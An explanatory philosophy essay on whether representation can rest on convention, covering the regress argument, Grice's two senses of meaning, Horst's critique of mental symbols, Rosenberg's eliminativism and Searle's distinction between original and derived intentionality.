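# Can representation rest on convention? The regress argument, derived intentionality and symbol grounding

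## Aboutness, symbols and conventions

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, the property of being about something or standing for it. The English word "cow" has this property, and so does a farmer's thought that one of her cows has got out. Philosophers have long asked where it comes from. The word "cow" stands for cows by convention, since English speakers happen to use it that way and could have used another sound. According to the regress argument, the same explanation cannot hold for everything that represents, thoughts included. The argument matters for theories of language and mind, and it also comes up in the debate over whether the symbols in a computer mean anything except to the people who use it.

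The word "cow", a farmer's thought about a cow, a painting of a cow and a cow's hoofprint in the mud by the farmer's gate are all arguably about cows. The word looks and sounds nothing like a cow, and French speakers use "vache" instead, so its connection to cows must lie in how people use it. The painting does look like a cow, and this resemblance seems to explain at least partly why it is about cows. A cow made the hoofprint, and someone who knows the countryside can learn from it that a cow went by. The thought is harder to explain in these ways. Presumably nothing in the farmer's head looks like a cow, she and her neighbours never agreed on what her thoughts should stand for, and she can think about cows that have never come near her.

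### Vehicle and content

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the simplest contrast: people have beliefs about icebergs, while an iceberg is about nothing. The term goes back to medieval philosophers and to the Latin verb *intendo*, to point or aim at, and Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist, brought it back into use. Despite its look it has no special link with intending to act. An intention to finish an article is about a future action much as a belief is about its subject, so intentions are only one example of intentionality among many, as Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, explains. Brentano held that all mental phenomena have the property and that nothing else does. Speaks treats this as a substantive claim that could turn out false, and it does need a defence, because the lines on a street map and the needle of a fuel gauge are about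 streets and petrol without being states of anybody's mind. (The usual defence is that maps and gauges borrow their aboutness from minds, which is the contrast between original and derived intentionality.)

Aboutness is also a strange sort of relation. If one person sits next to another, both of them must exist, and it makes no difference how anyone describes them. But beliefs and hopes can be about things that don't exist, as when children believe in Santa Claus. They can also depend on how a thing is described. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, a woman may hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler.

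To keep such cases straight, philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical item, such as ink on a page, a sound, a pattern of activity in nerve cells, or a state of a machine. The content is what the item represents, for instance that a cow is in the lane. The same content can have many vehicles, as when the farmer shouts the news to her son and then writes it on the kitchen blackboard. A single vehicle can also have different contents, since the letters of "gift" spell a present in English and poison in German. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that the distinction lets a scientist talk about some neural activity without having decided what it represents, or whether it represents anything. Egan, in her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that mental states are like words in that the same kind of state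 might have had another content or none. This view is contested for mental states, but hardly anyone would dispute it for ink and sound.

Content differs from reference, which is the actual thing an expression picks out. The name "Zeus" has no reference, because there is no Zeus. Speaks still counts it as a case of intentionality because it purports to be about someone, and one explanation is that it has a content that nothing in the world matches. Two expressions can also share a reference but differ in content. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may pick out the same animals, but someone who learns that Dolly the sheep has a heart does not thereby learn that she has kidneys.

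A theory of representation has to explain both why a state has any content at all and why it has one content rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates these two questions. The regress argument is mainly about the first.

### Getting it wrong

Suppose a prankster presses a carved wooden hoof into the mud by the gate. The farmer sees the mark and believes that a cow has gone through. She has misread the print of a piece of wood, so her belief is false but the mark is not. A real hoofprint can't be false either, because a mark that no hoof made is not a hoofprint.

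Many philosophers take this difference as the mark of representation, because a representation can be incorrect. The farmer's belief has a content, that a cow has gone through the gate, and the belief is incorrect if no cow has. A trace in the mud has no such content. It has a cause, and whoever finds the trace can reason well or badly about what that cause was. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who based a theory of content on information, said that a trace "indicates" what it is a trace of. On his definition, one state indicates another only if the other state obtains and, given normal background conditions, was certain to obtain. An indication therefore cannot be false, whereas beliefs often are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Joan sees a small fox and believes that a cat is there. If her belief were about whatever caused it, she could never be mistaken.

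Truth and falsity are only one way of being correct or incorrect. Perceptions can be illusory, desires can go unsatisfied, and a command, as Martínez notes, can misfire if nobody should obey it. Animals get things wrong too. Scrub jays, which store food and return for it, can be misled about where it is. A few thoughts, such as "I exist", look like exceptions because nobody can think them and be wrong. But the thinker's other beliefs can be false, and the test is met if beliefs are a kind of state that can go wrong.

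Tree rings are a harder case than hoofprints, because people do speak of them as a record of a tree's age. Martínez finds it awkward to call them representations at all, since onlookers may use them but nothing in the tree reads them. After severe droughts or fires, a tree may have fewer rings than years. On Martínez's view, if a forester then gets the tree's age wrong by counting its rings, the mistake lies in the forester's assumption that there is one ring for each year, not in the rings. Likewise, a hoofprint becomes evidence when somebody uses it as evidence, and only the conclusion that person draws can be true or false.

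### Two senses of "mean"

The difference is easy to miss in everyday English because the verb "mean" covers both cases. People say that smoke means fire and that the French word "feu" means fire. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) called these two uses natural and non-natural meaning. His example of natural meaning is "Those spots mean measles", and his example of non-natural meaning is "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full", which refers to a conductor's signal to the driver.

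Grice offered several tests for telling natural from non-natural meaning. Someone who says that the spots meant measles cannot add that the patient didn't have measles. Someone who says that three rings of the bell mean the bus is full can add, without contradiction, that the conductor made a mistake and the bus isn't full, so the possibility of error appears here too. The meaning of the rings also implies that somebody, the conductor, meant or should have meant something by them, while the meaning of the spots implies nothing of the kind. What the rings mean can be put in quotation marks, as "the bus is full", but no one would say that the spots mean "he has measles". Finally, "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles" restates the claim about the spots, but the parallel sentence about the bell does not restate what the rings mean. It treats the fact that the conductor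 rang three times as evidence that the bus is full, which it may well be, but that is different from what the signal means.

Augustine drew the distinction more than fifteen centuries before Grice. In *De doctrina christiana* he gave smoke and an animal's footprint as examples of natural signs, which lead people to knowledge of something else without anyone wishing to use them as signs. Conventional signs, he wrote, are those that living beings exchange to show one another their feelings, perceptions or thoughts. Grice preferred his own label, "non-natural", to "conventional", partly because certain gestures have non-natural meaning without being conventional in any ordinary sense. He suggested that to mean something non-naturally is, roughly, to intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with another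 man doesn't meet this condition, because the photograph would have the same effect if he came across it by accident. Drawing him a picture of the scene does, because he will believe what it shows only if he takes the drawing as an attempt to tell him something, and he can do that without any prior agreement about what the drawing stands for.

Smith (1998), in *Language, conventionality of*, observes that smoke will mean fire as long as the laws of nature stay the same, but that no law of nature connects "gold" with the metal. Speakers could have used another word, or used this word for something else, so they have to maintain the connection themselves. A few words, such as "moo", are partial exceptions because they sound a little like the noises they name. In Plato's *Cratylus*, Hermogenes maintains that names are correct only by convention, while Cratylus maintains that each thing has a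 naturally correct name. Socrates first builds a theory of natural correctness and then makes Cratylus admit that convention contributes something. Scholars still disagree about which view the dialogue supports, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Cratylus*. Most philosophers now agree with Hermogenes at least that the link between a word and what it stands for is arbitrary.

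### What counts as a convention

Something must sustain an arbitrary link, and the obvious candidate is convention. In the standard example, everyone in the United States drives on the right because the others do, though the left would work equally well. Everyone there also eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, because people would do both whatever their neighbours did. Loosely, a convention is an arbitrary regularity in a group that persists because it is already established there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the phrase "up to us" to sum up what most philosophical uses of the word have in common.

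Conventions are up to us, but most do not begin with an explicit agreement. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that languages develop by convention without anyone promising anything. It is harder to say what mental states a convention requires. Drivers seem to expect one another to keep right, and an expectation is about something. Whether every convention needs such expectations depends on the exact definition, for which David Lewis's 1969 analysis is still the starting point. On the loose notion of convention, it is natural to think that every convention does need them.

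### How much is conventional?

People who say that meaning is conventional may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that words are conventional. This is generally accepted in the weak sense that the link between word and thing is arbitrary, although the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Donald Davidson both denied that convention does much to explain how language works. On a view that goes back at least to John Locke in the seventeenth century, words take their content from the thoughts of the people who use them. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate this view with a sentence about Napoleon's exile. The ink marks are about Napoleon because they belong to a language whose users have beliefs about him and want to communicate about him. If those beliefs get their content in some other way, the explanation can stop with them, so the claim that words are conventional does not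 by itself start a regress.

A bolder claim is that all public symbols, including maps, road signs, gestures and pictures, get their content from convention. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a conventionalist account even of pictures. Grice's gestures and the drawing made for Mr X are awkward cases for the claim, and so are animal signals. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the monkeys that hear them run into the trees, look up or look down. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, takes each call's truth condition to be the circumstance in which the hearers' response would suit their survival. The calls are plainly public, but whether they are conventional depends on how much thought a convention requires. Even if every flag, gesture and painting got its content from convention, this claim, like the one about words, would not cover the thoughts of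 the people who maintain the conventions.

The third claim is that all representation is conventional, including those thoughts. Ink doesn't stand for anything by its own nature, and the same seems true of sounds and pencil lines, so it is easy to conclude that nothing stands for anything until somebody assigns it a meaning. A brain state is also physical, and nothing about its shape or chemistry obviously makes it a thought about cows, so its meaning can seem conventional too. This extends the claim from words and pictures to the minds that use them, and only the extended claim starts the regress.

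On the ordinary picture, a convention holds among creatures who notice what others do and expect them to keep doing it. Noticing and expecting are already states that are about something. If those states also got their content by convention, they would need an earlier convention, kept up by earlier thoughts, and those thoughts would need another. This regress makes it unclear how anything could ever have come to be about anything.

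## The regress argument, premise by premise

Suppose that the English word "cow" stands for cows. From there the regress argument goes as follows.

1. Whatever represents does so by a convention.
2. A convention holds only if its parties have states that represent.
3. By (1), those states represent only by a further convention. By (2), that convention has parties with representing states of their own, and so on.
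4. The series does not circle back.
5. A series in which every member borrows its content, with no source, gives content to none of them.
6. So nothing represents.

The word "cow" does represent something, so at least one premise must be false. Step 3 follows from (1) and (2), so the candidates are (1), (2), (4) and (5).

The usual response is to reject (1) and hold that something, most often thought, represents without any convention. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, borrows John Haugeland's label "Neo-Cartesian" for those who put the source of content in the mind, and counts John Searle and Jerry Fodor among them. Rejecting (2) means holding that conventions can exist among creatures whose states are not yet about anything. This is the approach of signalling models that descend from David Lewis's work. The philosophers Haugeland called Neo-Pragmatists reject (2)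 in another way, holding that content begins in a community's shared practices and reaches individual minds from there. Veit reports a difficulty that Daniel Hutto and Glenda Satne raise for this view: taking part in such practices requires intelligence, which seems to require intentionality, which in turn seems to require content.

Without premise (4), the series need not be endless. Gratton (1997), in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?*, illustrates this with teachers. Even if every teacher learned to teach from a teacher, there need not have been infinitely many, since a handful could have taught one another, or a single one could have taught herself. The endless line follows only if every teacher learned from a teacher not already in the line. Likewise, the farmer's words might get their content from her thoughts while her thoughts got theirs from her words. This seems no better than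 an endless series, since two people with no money can't pay a bill by lending to each other. Donald Davidson held that thought and language depend on each other and that neither comes first. But he didn't offer this as an account of how convention creates content, so his view is little help to someone who wants to keep (1) by denying (4).

Finally, someone who rejects (5) must allow that there could be an endless series in which every member gets its content from another. That sounds absurd, though some endless series are unproblematic.

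### From speechless elders to rules in the head

The early versions of the argument were about language. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell ridiculed the idea that words began with an agreement, since a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" would have had to resolve to call a cow a cow and a wolf a wolf. The elders would already have needed a language to debate this. John Locke had spoken of tacit agreement, where people never actually agree but the situation is as if they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think this fails too, because it is unclear what language people would use to make even an imaginary agreement.

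Russell's joke supports a weaker claim than (2). Elders who couldn't speak might still have thought about cows and wolves, so the joke shows at most that explicit agreement needs language. Russell himself compared the relation between a word and its meaning to a causal law governing how people use the word and what they do when they hear it. He wrote that a person can use a word correctly without being able to say what it means, just as a planet can move correctly without knowing Kepler's laws. But he also defined correct use as use that affects the average hearer in the way intended, and an intention is already about something.

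Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, found a regress in the view that the truths of logic are true by convention. There are infinitely many of these truths, so people can't adopt them one at a time and would have to adopt general conventions instead. One of Quine's examples is, roughly, that if a sentence is true, and an "if" sentence leading from it to a second sentence is also true, then the second sentence is to be true. Take "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the lane is muddy". To apply the convention to them, someone has to reason that if both are true then "the lane is muddy" is to be true, that both are true, and that "the lane is muddy" is therefore to be true. This reasoning goes from an "if" sentence and its first half to its second half, which is the kind of step people needed the convention for. Applying the convention to this new step takes another step of the same kind.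 Quine cited Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), where the Tortoise grants two premises but refuses the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise linking them to it, and then demands a fourth.

Quine also put the difficulty in terms of meaning, which brings it closer to the regress about representation. If the words "if", "not" and "every" mean nothing until certain conventions are in force, nobody can communicate those conventions, because doing so requires the same words. He saw that people could avoid this problem by adopting a convention through their behaviour and putting it into words later, just as they spoke before anyone wrote a grammar. He conceded that this account fits what people do. But he worried that behaviour that adopts a convention is hard to tell from behaviour that involves no convention, so a convention that is neither deliberate nor explicit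 may explain nothing and become "an idle label".

Anyone who rejects (2) and tries to explain content by conventions faces the same worry. Conventions that people state or think about presuppose content, and conventions that exist only in behaviour may be no more than ordinary regularities. Quine's doubt is more a challenge than a refutation, and Jared Warren has since tried to answer it for logic with an account of what it is to follow an implicit rule of inference.

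The philosophers Barbara Von Eckardt and Gerard O'Brien apply the argument directly to mental representation. If a vehicle stands for its object by convention, whoever uses it needs a rule for interpreting it. When the vehicle is a word, psychologists can hope to explain how a reader applies the rule by describing states in her head that represent the rule. But if those states also stood for things by convention, she would need further rules to interpret them, and further states to represent those rules, and so on without ever reaching an interpretation. This regress occurs within a single mind, so it would arise even for a creature that belonged to no community. The argument assumes that using a rule always requires representing it, which Wittgenstein and his interpreters dispute.

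### Horst's circle, demons and Lincoln

In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) directs a longer version of the argument at the computational theory of mind, on which thinking consists of operations on symbols in the head. In Fodor's formulation, to believe that Lincoln was president is to stand in a certain functional relation to a mental symbol that means that Lincoln was president. Horst asks what "means" can amount to here if mental symbols have meaning the way written ones do. It could be that someone intended the symbol to signify that Lincoln was president, that someone actually takes it to signify this, or that a convention licenses interpreting it this way. (He separately discusses the idea that it is enough if the symbol could in principle be interpreted this way.) The first two options require an author or an interpreter with mental states that are about something.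 A convention is not itself a mental state, but on Horst's view it requires people who share beliefs about how to use the symbol, which is premise (2).

It is hard to say who these people would be. Thinkers don't notice themselves writing or interpreting symbols when they think about Lincoln. A theory would be explaining something commonplace by something wildly unlikely if it said that supernatural beings or very sophisticated Martian psychologists do this for them.

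Horst then argues that outside interpreters would make no difference even if they existed. He imagines two worlds that human observers could not tell apart. One contains undetectable demons who can see each human mind as a computer. They assign interpretations to its symbols and can even cause new ones to appear. The other world has no demons, but it has the same people with the same experiences, and a completed psychology would have the same results there. Horst thinks the people in both worlds clearly have the same beliefs, desires and hopes. If the demons shuffled their interpretations, nobody's beliefs would change. But if beliefs got their content from the demons' conventions, people would have beliefs only in the world with demons.

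This relies heavily on intuition. Some philosophers hold that what a person's thoughts are about can depend on differences in her surroundings that she can't detect, and they would not accept that two worlds contain the same beliefs just because they seem the same to everyone in them. Horst wrote in a 2011 preface that he had once trusted intuitions about necessity and possibility much more. Still, the shuffling case is persuasive about interpreters who have no contact with the people whose minds they read. A conventionalist can reply that the relevant conventions belong to the thinkers themselves.

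Horst answers that reply with an argument that Thomas Reid and Edmund Husserl both used against Hume. Suppose Jones decides to let a symbol stand for Lincoln. He has to be aware of the symbol, and he also has to be able to think of Lincoln. Otherwise he could judge only that the symbol is about whatever it is about, which doesn't settle whom it stands for. But mental symbols are in the theory to explain how people can think of things outside their minds at all. If Jones has to think of Lincoln before he can give the symbol its meaning, the symbol can't be what enables him to think of Lincoln.

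The argument shows only that Jones must be able to think of Lincoln without that particular symbol. Horst allows that this prior access may be dim and indirect, as when someone knows a number only as the limit of a series. A defender of mental symbols could therefore say that Jones first thought of Lincoln through another symbol, such as one for "the president during the Civil War". But that symbol needs a meaning too, and if Jones assigned it, he needed a still earlier way to think of Lincoln. So either some thought is about Lincoln without an assignment, which contradicts (1), or the regress follows.

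Horst's last objection is that the account is both circular and regressive. It is circular because it explains the content of thoughts by the meaning of symbols, and the meaning of symbols by the thoughts of those who use them. It is regressive because it explains a creature's belief by a symbol, the symbol's meaning by the mental states of its interpreter, and those states by further symbols. The interpreter may be the same creature or a different one. In either case, a theory meant to explain the intentionality of all mental states has only explained one mental state by another.

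Fodor could fairly reply that he agreed that words get their meaning from thoughts and denied that mental symbols get theirs in the same way. Horst answers that Fodor still ascribes the same kind of semantic property to both, even if they acquire it differently, and that the problem is the kind of property itself. This answer is convincing only if a word's meaning consists in the intentions or conventions behind it. If "means" refers to something else when applied to a mental symbol, such as a causal relation to Lincoln, the circle does not arise. Horst's conclusion is conditional, but his argument is still a strong case against premise (1), because (1) says that thoughts have content in the way words do.

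### When an endless series is harmless

An endless series isn't a problem in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out, every natural number has a successor, which is a new number, and few people object to there being infinitely many numbers. The claim that every event has an earlier event as its cause produces a series with the same structure, but what we know about events makes it more troublesome. The Big Bang seems to have happened a finite time ago, and if there is a shortest time in which anything can change, infinitely many events won't fit between then and now.

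The convention regress faces the same difficulty if each convention has to be older than the one it supports, since creatures capable of conventions have not existed forever. The objection in (5) is different. *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas* (Wieland 2010) separates the two with Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians. Suppose that every unreliable person must have a guard, and that all guards are unreliable. Then infinitely many guards are needed, and if the world has only nineteen, some unreliable people will go without. Infinitely many guards would answer this objection but not the second, which is that hiring a guard helps only if someone guards him first, so hiring guards never gets anyone safely guarded. Likewise, (5) doesn't depend on how many conventions there have been, because if every convention needs content from elsewhere before it can supply any, adding more conventions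 only postpones the problem.

Borrowed money illustrates this. A man asks his neighbour for ten pounds. She has none, but promises to pass on whatever she can borrow from her sister, who makes the same promise about a cousin. If everyone in the line has only such a promise, the man will never get his ten pounds, even if the line is endless. A line of ancestors is different. The man needed his mother to exist, and she needed hers, but each was alive in her own right before she had a child. An endless line of human ancestors would conflict with what we know about evolution, but everyone in it would still be fully human.

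The defender of (5) thinks conventions are like the loans. The word "cow" has its content today because of what English speakers expect of each other today, and by (1) those expectations would also need a convention that is in force today. A conventionalist might reply that conventions are more like ancestors. Each generation learns to speak and think from the one before, which could already do both, so every member of the series has content and we can explain where it got it. This reply makes (5) look less certain than it first seemed, but it does little to help the conventionalist, because human history had a beginning and even an endless chain of teachers would not explain why there was any content to hand down.

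A regress usually credited to F. H. Bradley shows why this last point matters. Suppose someone asks what it is for an apple to be red, and is told that the apple is bound to the property of redness. Being bound to something is also a way for things to be, so it needs its own account, which will need another, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether this is a problem depends on the question. The series won't help someone who doesn't understand what it is for a thing to be some way, because every answer uses that notion. Someone who already understands it, and only wants to know what in the world makes the sentences true, may be satisfied, since the one fact about the apple can make all of them true. The question about content is like the first, because it asks how anything can be about anything, and an answer that mentions what people believe already uses aboutness.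 Supposing instead that a single pattern of behaviour makes all the levels of convention hold would mean giving up (2), because a convention could then rest on something that doesn't represent.

Ingvar Johansson's test for a vicious regress leads to the same conclusion. By this test, a regress is vicious when the definition of what comes first depends on what comes later. The convention regress is therefore vicious if being about cows is defined as having a place in a convention among creatures with thoughts. An article also called *Infinite Regress Arguments* (2013) accepts the test with some qualifications.

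The phrase "with no source" in (5) is also essential. Cameron (2022), in *Supplement to Infinite Regress Arguments*, points out that everything might rest on something fundamental even if some chains of dependence never end. An endless line of borrowers is harmless if there is a bank behind each of them. A state that had content without any convention would play the bank's role for representation, but (1) rules out such a state. Orilia, in *Bradley's Regress and Ungrounded Dependence*, accepts an endless regress of facts with no such source as harmless, and even as explaining what holds a fact together. Someone who wanted to reject (5) could take this as a model, but would have to show that being about something can also depend on further things without end.

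### The regress against a language of thought

Philosophers have used a similar argument against the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, distinguish versions about how people learn a language, how they understand it and how its sentences come to have meaning. In each version, the hypothesis explains a fact about English with an inner language, and the critic asks what explains the same fact about the inner language. If the explanation is another language, a regress follows. If it is something else, the critic asks why it could not explain the fact about English directly. Simon Blackburn thought that such arguments destroy any theory that explains the meaning of words by translating them into another medium.

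Fodor said that nobody learns the language of thought, because it is innate. Innateness doesn't answer the regress about understanding or meaning. Fodor said that people understand the inner language in a different sense from English, and Tim Crane said that its sentences have their meaning in a very different way from English sentences. Either reply stops the regress. But as Laurence and Margolis point out, neither answers the charge that the inner language is an unnecessary detour.

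Their own reply is that the charge assumes that explaining English is the only reason to believe in a language of thought, when there are others. People don't respond to their surroundings in a fixed way, which makes sense if inner representations come between what happens to them and what they do. They can also reason about what might be the case and cope with situations they have never met, which suggests a system that can build indefinitely many representations out of parts. Given these reasons, the inner language is not idle under either of two accounts of meaning. A defender may explain the meaning of English words by the meaning of mental symbols, or she may apply the same kind of theory to both, for instance by saying that words get their meaning from their use and mental symbols from their role in thinking.

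This disposes of the second half of the dilemma, but that half was never part of the argument from (1) to (6), which doesn't depend on whether the inner language is a detour. The argument requires only that some representations, inner or public, get their content from something other than convention, and Laurence and Margolis don't try to settle what that is. They do mention one reason, taken from Fodor, to look for it in the head. Whether someone says "cow" depends on what she wants to tell people as well as on what the word means, while having a thought is not usually voluntary. So if causal laws connect any symbols with cows, they are more likely to be laws about mental symbols than about English words.

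### Accepting that nothing represents

A few philosophers accept (6). The familiar form of eliminativism, which Paul and Patricia Churchland defended, denies that beliefs and desires exist, but it allows that sentences could have content in a community that uses them. Veit defends a stronger view, global content eliminativism, on which nothing is about anything. He names Alex Rosenberg as perhaps its most outspoken advocate.

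Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, argues partly from a regress of interpretation. A red octagon at a crossroads means "stop" only because people interpret it that way. Suppose a circuit in someone's brain stores the information that Paris is the capital of France. Rosenberg asks what makes that circuit about Paris. If a second circuit interprets the first, the second must be about both the first circuit and Paris, so there are now two things to explain instead of one. Putting the interpreter in another person's brain, or in an immaterial soul, doesn't help. The conscious feeling that one's thoughts are about things doesn't help either, since Rosenberg takes conscious images and silent speech to be further items in the brain whose aboutness also needs explaining.

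The argument so far shows only that content can't always come from interpretation, and a philosopher who rejects (1) would agree. To reach (6), Rosenberg also needs the claim that nothing else could supply content. He considers evolution the only serious candidate, and argues that natural selection is too coarse to give a state one content rather than another. For example, selection can't settle whether a man who mistakes a currawong, a crow-like Australian bird, for a crow has a false belief that it is a crow or a true belief that it is a crow or a currawong. But the difficulty of saying exactly which content a state has does not by itself show that it has none. Rosenberg's main ground for denying all intentionality is his judgement that every research programme for explaining it has so far failed.

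In *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022), Rosenberg adds evidence from neuroscience. Researchers can tell where a rat is and predict which path it will take by recording which cells fire in its brain, in what order and how strongly. They don't need to mention what the cells' activity is about, and Rosenberg infers that it isn't about anything. He expects the same of human brains, which have similar cells in a similar arrangement. The inference is weak, because someone can also describe every letter on a page by its shape and position without mentioning what the page is about, and that doesn't show that the page is about nothing.

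The best-known objection to eliminativism is that it undermines itself. If nothing is about anything, then the sentence "nothing is about anything" isn't about anything either, and it is hard to see how it could be true or how anyone could believe it. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, complains that eliminativists avoid the word "belief" but use other notions that involve aboutness, as when Rosenberg writes that the brain stores information and misinformation. Rosenberg replies in *How to be an Eliminativist* that he means information in the mathematical sense, where a signal carries information if it changes how probable something is. This reply works for information, since a hoofprint can carry it in that sense without being about a cow, but misinformation is harder to explain because a hoofprint can't be false. An eliminativist could say that a signal misinforms when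 it raises the probability of something that isn't so, but it is doubtful that this amounts to getting something wrong.

Rosenberg also has an account of why people talk as if thoughts had content. Early humans survived on the savanna by predicting one another and hunting together, and treating others as creatures with beliefs and goals helped them do it. Grunts and gestures became commands, requests and finally sentences, and he maintains that no stage of this process required content. One critic, van Woudenberg (2020), notes in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science* how odd it is that, on Rosenberg's account, a theory that worked so well and that people cannot give up is completely false. This is not incoherent, though, because false theories can be useful. The account also suggests that an eliminativist might regard her own writings as noises and marks that change what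 other people do.

Whether eliminativists can also be correct is a separate question. Paul Churchland answered the charge of self-refutation with a parody, in which a believer in vital spirit argues that anyone who denies its existence must be dead, and so can't be saying anything meaningful. The parody shows that the charge can beg the question by assuming the theory of meaning that the eliminativist rejects. But opponents of vital spirit could explain life in another way, and a global eliminativist needs a comparable explanation of what makes a theory right. Rosenberg admitted in 2015 that this was "one very large problem". He rejects the idea that truth depends on convention or agreement, and the only alternative he sees is that it comes from a state that has original intentionality and matches the world. He thought eliminativists could avoid the conclusion that they cannot express the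 truth of their own theory, but he left the argument for another occasion. In 2022 he still counted the charge of self-refutation among three serious issues that eliminativists had to deal with.

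## Original, derived and as-if intentionality

The usual reply to the regress, that thoughts represent without any convention, relies on a distinction between original and derived intentionality. A thing's intentionality is derived if it comes from the intentionality of something else, and original if it does not. If anything has original intentionality, the regress can end there.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, proposed the phrase "original intentionality" while discussing whether a computer could understand anything. He wrote that one reason for doubt is that a computer's symbols mean only what people say they mean. Their intentionality is borrowed, like that of smoke signals and writing, whereas genuine understanding is intentional "in its own right". Haugeland didn't think this settled the question, because it isn't obvious what a thing must be like to have original intentionality.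 Leaving magical answers aside, he thought it must depend on the thing's structure or its dispositions in relation to its environment. Nothing a book does depends on what is printed in it, which is one reason readers credit its opinions to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them when it found evidence against them, which would suggest that the opinions were its own. So Haugeland's distinction doesn't by itself imply that people have original intentionality and machines lack it.

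### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle used "intrinsic" for what Haugeland called "original" intentionality. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the article best known for its Chinese room argument about computers, he took it to be an empirical fact that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals. In his reply to critics in the same journal, he contrasted intrinsic intentionality with intentionality that exists only relative to an observer. By the time of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he had a threefold distinction, which he introduced with three sentences about thirst. Jafarov (2019) discusses these sentences in detail in *Intentionality and Perception*.

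A man who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty". His sentence literally ascribes to him a desire to drink, and if it is true, he has that desire. A woman who says that her unwatered lawn is thirsty is speaking metaphorically about its capacity to absorb water, since a lawn has no desires. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and does not count it as a kind of intentionality. It is literally true that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

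Neither the lawn nor the sentence has a mental life, but the sentence really means something, so a translator who renders it as "I am very hungry" has mistaken its content. No one can misidentify what the lawn wants in this way, because it doesn't want anything.

Searle thought that giving up the as-if category would lead to absurdity. Everything follows the laws of nature, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a plan. If having a desire were no different from behaving as if one had it, a stone rolling downhill would want to reach the bottom. His main opponent on this subject, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, recommended describing a thing as having beliefs and desires when that is the best way to predict what it will do, which he called taking the intentional stance. A lecturer could describe her lectern as a rational being that believes it is at the centre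 of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but the description would add nothing because physics already explains why the lectern stays put.

Jafarov concludes that Searle's objection is unfair and that Dennett can tell lecterns from people. But Dennett does so by asking how much a description helps, while Searle thought there was a further fact about whether a thing has desires, however helpful it is to talk as if it did.

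### How a sound gets its content

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle asked how people get "from the physics to the semantics", or from sounds in the air to an assertion or a promise. His answer relies on conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for a mental state to be satisfied. The belief that it is raining is satisfied if it is raining, and the desire for salt is satisfied if the person gets some salt.

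Searle holds that minds create derived intentionality by imposing conditions of satisfaction on things that had none. In one of his examples, a soldier raises his arm as an agreed signal to a comrade that the enemy is retreating. The belief he is expressing is satisfied if the enemy is retreating. His intention to raise his arm is satisfied if the arm goes up because he intended it to. This belief and intention alone would not make the movement correct or incorrect. But the soldier also intends the movement to have the same condition of satisfaction as the belief, so the signal is wrong if the enemy is advancing.

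Horst points out that, on this account, a speech act depends on mental states in two ways. An assertion about Lincoln, for example, is about him because it expresses a belief about him, and the sounds express that belief because the speaker intends them to. The speaker need not hold the belief. A liar who says that it is raining gives her words the same truth condition as an honest speaker would, so they are false if it is not raining. But somebody practising German pronunciation can repeat "es regnet" ("it is raining") without saying anything true or false about the weather.

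This explains what a person means on an occasion, but "es regnet" has a meaning even when nobody is using it. Speaks describes a two-step proposal that builds on Grice's work. The first step, which is Grice's, is that what a speaker means by an expression depends on her intentions towards her audience. The second is that what the expression means in a community depends on what its speakers mean by it, or would mean. Critics object that people also use language to think, with no audience, and that speakers in ordinary conversation often seem to lack the elaborate intentions that Grice required. Speaks nevertheless reports widespread, though far from universal, agreement that mental states can somehow explain the meaning of words. The reply to the regress depends on some such explanation, which need not be the Gricean one.

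### Original, intrinsic, non-conventional, conscious

Searle's word "intrinsic" is confusing because in metaphysics it means a property that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A stone's mass is intrinsic in this sense, but its weight is not, since the stone would weigh less on the moon. The content of thoughts may be like weight, which depends on the stone's surroundings but not on anyone's decision.

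Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example (1975) is the usual reason for thinking so. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a woman on Earth might have had a double on Twin Earth who matched her in every internal respect. (Human bodies contain water, so the match can't be perfect, but few philosophers think this matters.) Putnam argued that "water" refers to H2O when the Earth woman uses the word and to XYZ when her double does. Other philosophers extended the argument to thoughts. If a trickster fills a jug on Earth with XYZ and the woman thinks it contains water, she is wrong, but her double would be right if she had the corresponding thought about a jug of XYZ at home.

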